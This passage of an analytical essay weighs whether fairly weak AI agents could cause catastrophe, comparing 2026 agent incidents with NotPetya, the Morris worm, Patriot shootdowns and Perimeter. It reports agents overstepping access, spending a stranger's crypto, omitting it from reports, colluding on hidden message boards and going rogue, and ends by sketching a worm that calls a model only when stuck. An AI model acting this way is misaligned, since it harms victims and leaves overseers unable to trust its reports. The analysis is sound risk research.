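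The models labelled "frontier" in the table are also soon superseded. On 19 November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already out of date. If open-weight models trail frontier models by four to eight months, then by about March 2027 anyone could download a model about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether agents could set up on their own inside AI companies

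METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, and found that they lacked the means for a highly robust deployment. Between 16 February and 16 March, the companies let METR read their internal models' written reasoning and told it how they used and monitored their agents.

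METR also drew on an exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

The attack on Hugging Face came about four months after METR's assessment and fits its conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents' runs but had not approved their message board or the attack, and seems to have known about neither at the time. The group was large and active, but it depended on those runs and faded when they ended. The later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure may be a sign of greater robustness, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine it.

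A desperate government would affect agents' opportunity to go rogue more than their ability to do so. If it had switched off its monitoring, a rogue deployment that would be fragile inside Google might last for months. The same agents would have a harder time surviving a determined search, for example by a victorious enemy that took over the data centre.

### What incident reports cannot show

We cannot infer from these incidents how often agents misbehave, because for most of them nobody has published the number of uneventful runs. Suppose a leading developer runs ten million agent tasks and reports 20 serious incidents, while a besieged government runs 10,000 tasks and has two serious incidents that it never reports. The public would see 20 incidents from the developer and none from the government, even though the government's rate would be 100 times as high, at 200 per million tasks compared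 with the developer's two.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. This gives a very rough participation rate of at most about 12%, but some of the other agents may never have found the board.

Leading developers also record what their agents do, which lets them discover incidents that other operators would miss, though even they can take months. OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI identified or published most of those months later. In one incident, an agent that was supposed to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system, kept its access after someone had reversed its changes, and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It did not tell its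 evaluators. Kovacs (2026) covered the same disclosures in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*.

Another incident on the list was easy to miss. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed test currency for a programming task and could not get any. It found a stranger's wallet that it could open with publicly known details, briefly considered whether using the money was ethical, decided that the funds were effectively abandoned, and spent some. Its final report left out where the funds had come from, so an operator who read only that report would have seen a finished task. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the currency had no real value and that OpenAI did not find out about the incident until 25 September.

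Some incidents became public because outsiders went looking. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left while sharing answers to a timed research task. They posted in a part of an old German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers who found the posts believe OpenAI had discovered the activity earlier, because posting dropped sharply at one point. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites. The public record is therefore incomplete even for a company under close scrutiny.

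Independent assessments have gaps too. METR let companies leave its *Frontier Risk Report* exercise without public notice and remove or anonymise private information. It also refrained from making some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor central to its assessment. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

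Ordinary customers disclose less, and many may never notice an incident. Risky Business, a security newsletter, asked whether a bank that rents a frontier model would notice it leaving the network, given that leading laboratories and AISI had needed days. Very few public reports involve open-weight models, probably more because of who keeps and publishes records than because of how the models behave. The incidents that weak agents cause may also be less newsworthy. Lemkin's deleted database made the news partly because he had an audience, which most people who lose a folder of files to an agent don't have.

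The record also makes strong models look worse than they are in everyday use. The attacks on Hugging Face and the open-source project came from hacking tests, the agents at Epoch AI had an impossible task, and AISI had switched off filters that paying customers cannot remove. A company that uses the same models to answer customers' emails should expect far less trouble. A government that uses them to attack an enemy's power grid would come closer to the test conditions, because it too would want hacking ability and as few refusals as possible.

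None of the reported incidents appears to involve a government losing a war. The Trajectory Labs agents come closest in one respect, because a ruler facing defeat might well give his agents the same order never to give up. But those agents were seeking the answers to mathematics problems, and the company that ran them stopped the tests within two weeks.

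## What simpler self-spreading programs and automated weapons have done

Governments used automated systems in conflicts long before AI agents existed. Those systems could not reason or plan, so studying their record is one way to test whether a system must be highly capable to do great harm.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through Ukraine, where Russia had been waging a limited war for three years. Russian military hackers had broken into the small company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. They sent NotPetya to those firms disguised as a software update.

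NotPetya followed fixed rules. On each computer, it collected login details that Windows kept in memory and tried them on other machines in the same network. It also used two attack tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency a few months earlier. Microsoft had patched the flaws those tools exploited, but NotPetya could take an administrator's password from one unpatched computer and use it to get into hundreds of patched ones. After about an hour, it restarted the machine and encrypted the index that Windows needed to find files. The screen displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the data.

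NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine mainly because international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, rather than by searching the internet for victims. It also hit companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired (2018) that Maersk recovered partly by luck. The only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network was on a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it.

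Russia denied responsibility for the attack. In February 2018 a British minister, quoted by DW, blamed the Russian military, and the White House agreed, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

People usually put the damage from NotPetya near $10 billion, which CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives as the top of the range. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former official, confirmed to Greenberg. Firmer figures are smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion, and six large companies reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion is an estimate of other victims' losses.

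Axios also cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected computers. The 80% can't be a share of the $10 billion, because that would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world, which is less than those six foreign companies lost.

Even the lowest of these totals is close to the $1 billion that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used as their threshold for severe harm. However, nobody has shown that NotPetya killed anyone, and Ukraine's banks and public services recovered. Because it did not kill many people or wreck a country, it falls short of the kind of catastrophe premise 3 requires.

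A defender of premise 3 could also say that NotPetya required great ability from the people who made it. The NSA had built the best attack tools in the world, and the Russian unit was experienced. Its other attacks caused blackouts (Fry and Rebo, *Summary*, 2020). This is a good objection to the idea that anybody could have done it. But once skilled people have written an attack tool, a program with no skill of its own can use it, and so can a weak agent. The agent needs only the tool and a way into the target's systems, and a government that wants its agents to attack an enemy will provide both.

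Russia was not losing the war in 2017 either, so NotPetya is a poor example of a desperate gamble. It gives some support to the critics of premise 1 who say that comfortable governments can be careless too.

### The Morris worm

Unlike NotPetya, the Morris worm was apparently not meant to do damage. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988 to show that security on the early internet was poor. It guessed passwords, exploited flaws in common programs and took advantage of computers that let users of certain other machines log in without a password. Morris meant it to spread quietly and use little of each machine's processing time.

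According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would stop the worm by making their machines always report having one, so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when a machine reported a copy. He expected that restarts, which usually happened every week or two, would remove the extra copies. But he badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine.

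As an invented example, suppose a computer restarts every ten days and one contact in seven adds a copy of the worm. If a copy elsewhere contacts the computer once every two days, it gains 0.5 ÷ 7 × 10 ≈ 0.7 extra copies before the next restart, which nobody would notice. If copies contact it 50 times a day, it gains about 71. Each extra copy also contacts other computers, so the contact rate rises as the worm spreads. In the real outbreak, computers slowed until they were useless, and many universities and research centres disconnected from the network.

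Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. An operator who plans to stop a runaway agent with a command should therefore check whether the command has to travel over a system the agent could overload.

The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet, is little more than a guess. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later wrote that he was present when someone guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The court gave firmer figures for the cost of dealing with the worm, which ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per affected site.

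The worm did lead to better defences. Within weeks the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents, and Ukraine's CERT-UA is one of many national teams that later followed its model. This is fairly good evidence that early failures can serve as warnings. But the incident was public, it happened in peacetime, and the victims were free to share what they knew.

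### Why the two programs died out

NotPetya destroyed the machines it infected, so each copy had about an hour to spread. For the number of copies to keep growing, each one had to make more than one new copy in that time. An hour was plenty inside a company's network, and Greenberg reports that one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds. But once NotPetya had spread through a network, it had no other machines to infect. A week after the attack, Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers, which closed the program's original way in.

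The Morris worm stayed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. Other infected computers could then reinfect the machine, but within days programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analysed the worm and told administrators how to close the few security holes it used, and nobody released a second version.

Neither program was built to last, so their disappearance is weak evidence about programs that are. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. It regularly contacted a changing list of internet addresses for instructions, and a group of companies blocked its creators by registering those addresses first. Even so, hundreds of thousands of machines still carried the worm years later. Sality, a family of malicious programs that dates from 2003, also lasted. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers discussed the takedown of its botnet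 in an interview with SiliconANGLE.

Conficker was only fixed code, yet it came close to the lasting population that a weak system cannot produce under premise 3. It also shows why Richard Ngo was not very worried about such populations. Conficker mostly sat on old computers and did little once it was cut off from its creators. An AI agent would not have to wait for instructions in the same way, so a population of agents on the same machines might do more harm. How much more would depend on what a model small enough to run on them could do.

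### Patriot batteries in 2003

A self-spreading program has to get into other people's systems on its own, while the crew of an automated weapon connects it to missiles in advance. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, identifies them and guides its own missiles to them. In automatic mode, it can fire without a further order. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

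On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing the jet's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The software's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The army had trained the crew to react fast and trust the system,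 but had not taught them enough about spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery had been keeping its launchers on standby, which gave people a chance to check before anything fired. An officer then ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, apparently meaning only that they should prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they obeyed.

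In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries made two fatal errors, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Yet two of the 11 targets those figures cover, or 18%, were friendly. When a weapon monitors mostly harmless traffic, even a very low error rate can mean that a large share of its targets are harmless.

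These shootdowns were malfunctions. They support the objection that permissions can replace ability, because the software only needed to be able to aim, and it already had authority to fire or a crew that trusted it. They also show the objection's limit, since a Patriot battery could kill the people in an aircraft but could not have started a second war by itself.

### The false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter system

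Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite report that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Reports of four more followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

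Petrov said he had not been sure of his decision, but he gave several reasons for it. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

Petrov's job was to report what the system showed, and he had no power to launch anything. Later retellings have exaggerated his role into refusing an order to fire or holding back from pressing a button. He stopped an error before it reached people who would have had only minutes to judge it. Those minutes might have been dangerous, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very bad. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the Soviet leadership would have launched on the satellite warning alone, but nobody can say how likely a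 launch was.

Perimeter, a Soviet command system that Western writers call the Dead Hand, had nothing to do with this alarm, though people often link the two. It entered service only in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, partly from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former officer who had worked on it. In a crisis the leadership could switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the general staff was lost, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets to fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles.

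Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but that the leadership rejected it. Popular accounts nonetheless often describe a machine that would destroy the world without anybody's involvement. Much about Perimeter remains secret, including how much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse. Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because leaders who knew they could retaliate even after their own deaths would feel less pressure to act on an uncertain warning.

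Perimeter was designed for a government so desperate that its leaders were already dead, yet its designers left the last step to people. This is some evidence against the assumption that a desperate state will hand everything to a machine. But the designers made that choice in peacetime, with years to think about it. A government that improvises such a system in the last month of a war may be less careful.

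A human also checked the decision to fire on the Tornado, but the check failed. Petrov and the Patriot crew both had minutes or less to decide. Petrov knew the satellite system's faults and had a reason to doubt this particular warning, while the Patriot crew's orders and training favoured firing, and they believed they would die if they waited. A human check therefore helps only if the person has some independent information and feels free to disagree. An exhausted officer who approves an agent's targets all night might add almost no protection.

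### Small models in attack tools

Attackers now put language models into programs that previously ran on fixed code. The two best-documented cases are misuse, because people chose the targets and wanted the harm, but they still show what fairly weak models can contribute to an attack.

The first is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency responsible for CERT-UA, then published a shorter notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). Attackers used a compromised email account to send government offices an attachment that seemed to come from a ministry. When somebody opened it, LAMEHUG collected details of the computer, searched three common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers.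 SSSCIP linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

SSSCIP says an unnamed language model turned written descriptions into commands. The Hacker News (2025) identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face and received one-line Windows commands in return.

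A programmer could have written those commands into the malware in advance, so the model added very little, though it may have made the malware harder to recognise because the commands could differ from one computer to the next. LAMEHUG was an experiment carried out in a real war. It did not spread by itself, and cutting off its access to the model would have disabled it.

ARTEX, a free tool for testing networks by attacking them, is much more capable. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. It runs several agents at once but has no model of its own, so the user connects one. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*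 (2026) reports that the FBI found attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, because the models were capable and cheap and did not refuse when the attacker described the work as security testing.

Some reports exaggerate the results. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company, gave the hackers access to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this was the number they tried to enter. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. In South Korea, police arrested seven people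 over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX, that took about 8.2 million records.

A low success rate is little comfort when each attempt takes so little effort. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that organisations overlook, such as old services and websites for suppliers. An earlier case involved even less technical skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an unsophisticated Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI to get into more than 600 security devices in 55 countries within six weeks. The devices' owners had left login pages open to the internet and chosen weak passwords, so he got in without exploiting any flaws in the devices themselves.

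ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, removed the original on 8 October, but copies stayed in circulation. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 control panels exposed to the internet in early November. Attackers have used one modified version, AntiFox, to look for Amazon cloud passwords, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

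One ARTEX campaign resembles the self-funding agents in METR's threat model. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their own working notes to Amazon's decoy systems. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how the agents had been stealing passwords for commercial AI models and using them to pay for further searches. Amazon could not confirm everything the agents claimed to have stolen. People had told the agents which countries to search and which targets to avoid, so they were not rogue. But if their operators had vanished in mid-October, the agents might have had the means to continue for a while.

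### Fixed code and adaptive agents

The older systems show that access and speed can cause billions of dollars of damage, or kill people, with no intelligence at work in the moment. They cannot show how often an AI agent would turn against its operator, because none of them had aims. A misaligned agent with the same access could do at least as much damage, and it might also choose when and where to do it.

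Cases as bad as NotPetya are also rare, and people remember it because very few of the many thousands of malicious programs have done comparable harm. It shows that a program can do great harm without being very capable, but one such case isn't enough to estimate how often a careless government's AI agent would do so.

An agent might outlast fixed code because it can change its methods. On 3 December 2026 Amazon described an agent that entered one of its decoys and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent tried five ways of taking data out, switching each time one failed. Amazon was only moderately confident that no person was directing it. The repairs that ended the Morris worm would have been less effective against such an agent.

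An agent can also fail where fixed code would work. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker who let an agent running on a DeepSeek model choose and attack targets without approval. According to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, the agent's first attack failed because the target was not set up as the attack required. The agent then looked for better targets and found new attack code on its own. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the hacker's manual work. Agents also spread much more slowly. NotPetya was small enough to cross a network in seconds, while the agents in Palisade's experiments took at least half an hour to make each copy.

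An attacker could combine fixed code, which would do the copying, with a model that ran on a few of the machines and was used only when the code got stuck. The experimental AI worm also ran its model on only some of the computers it infected. The combined program could spread through most of a network almost as fast as NotPetya. The model would not have to be especially good, because people would already have written the hardest parts of the program.
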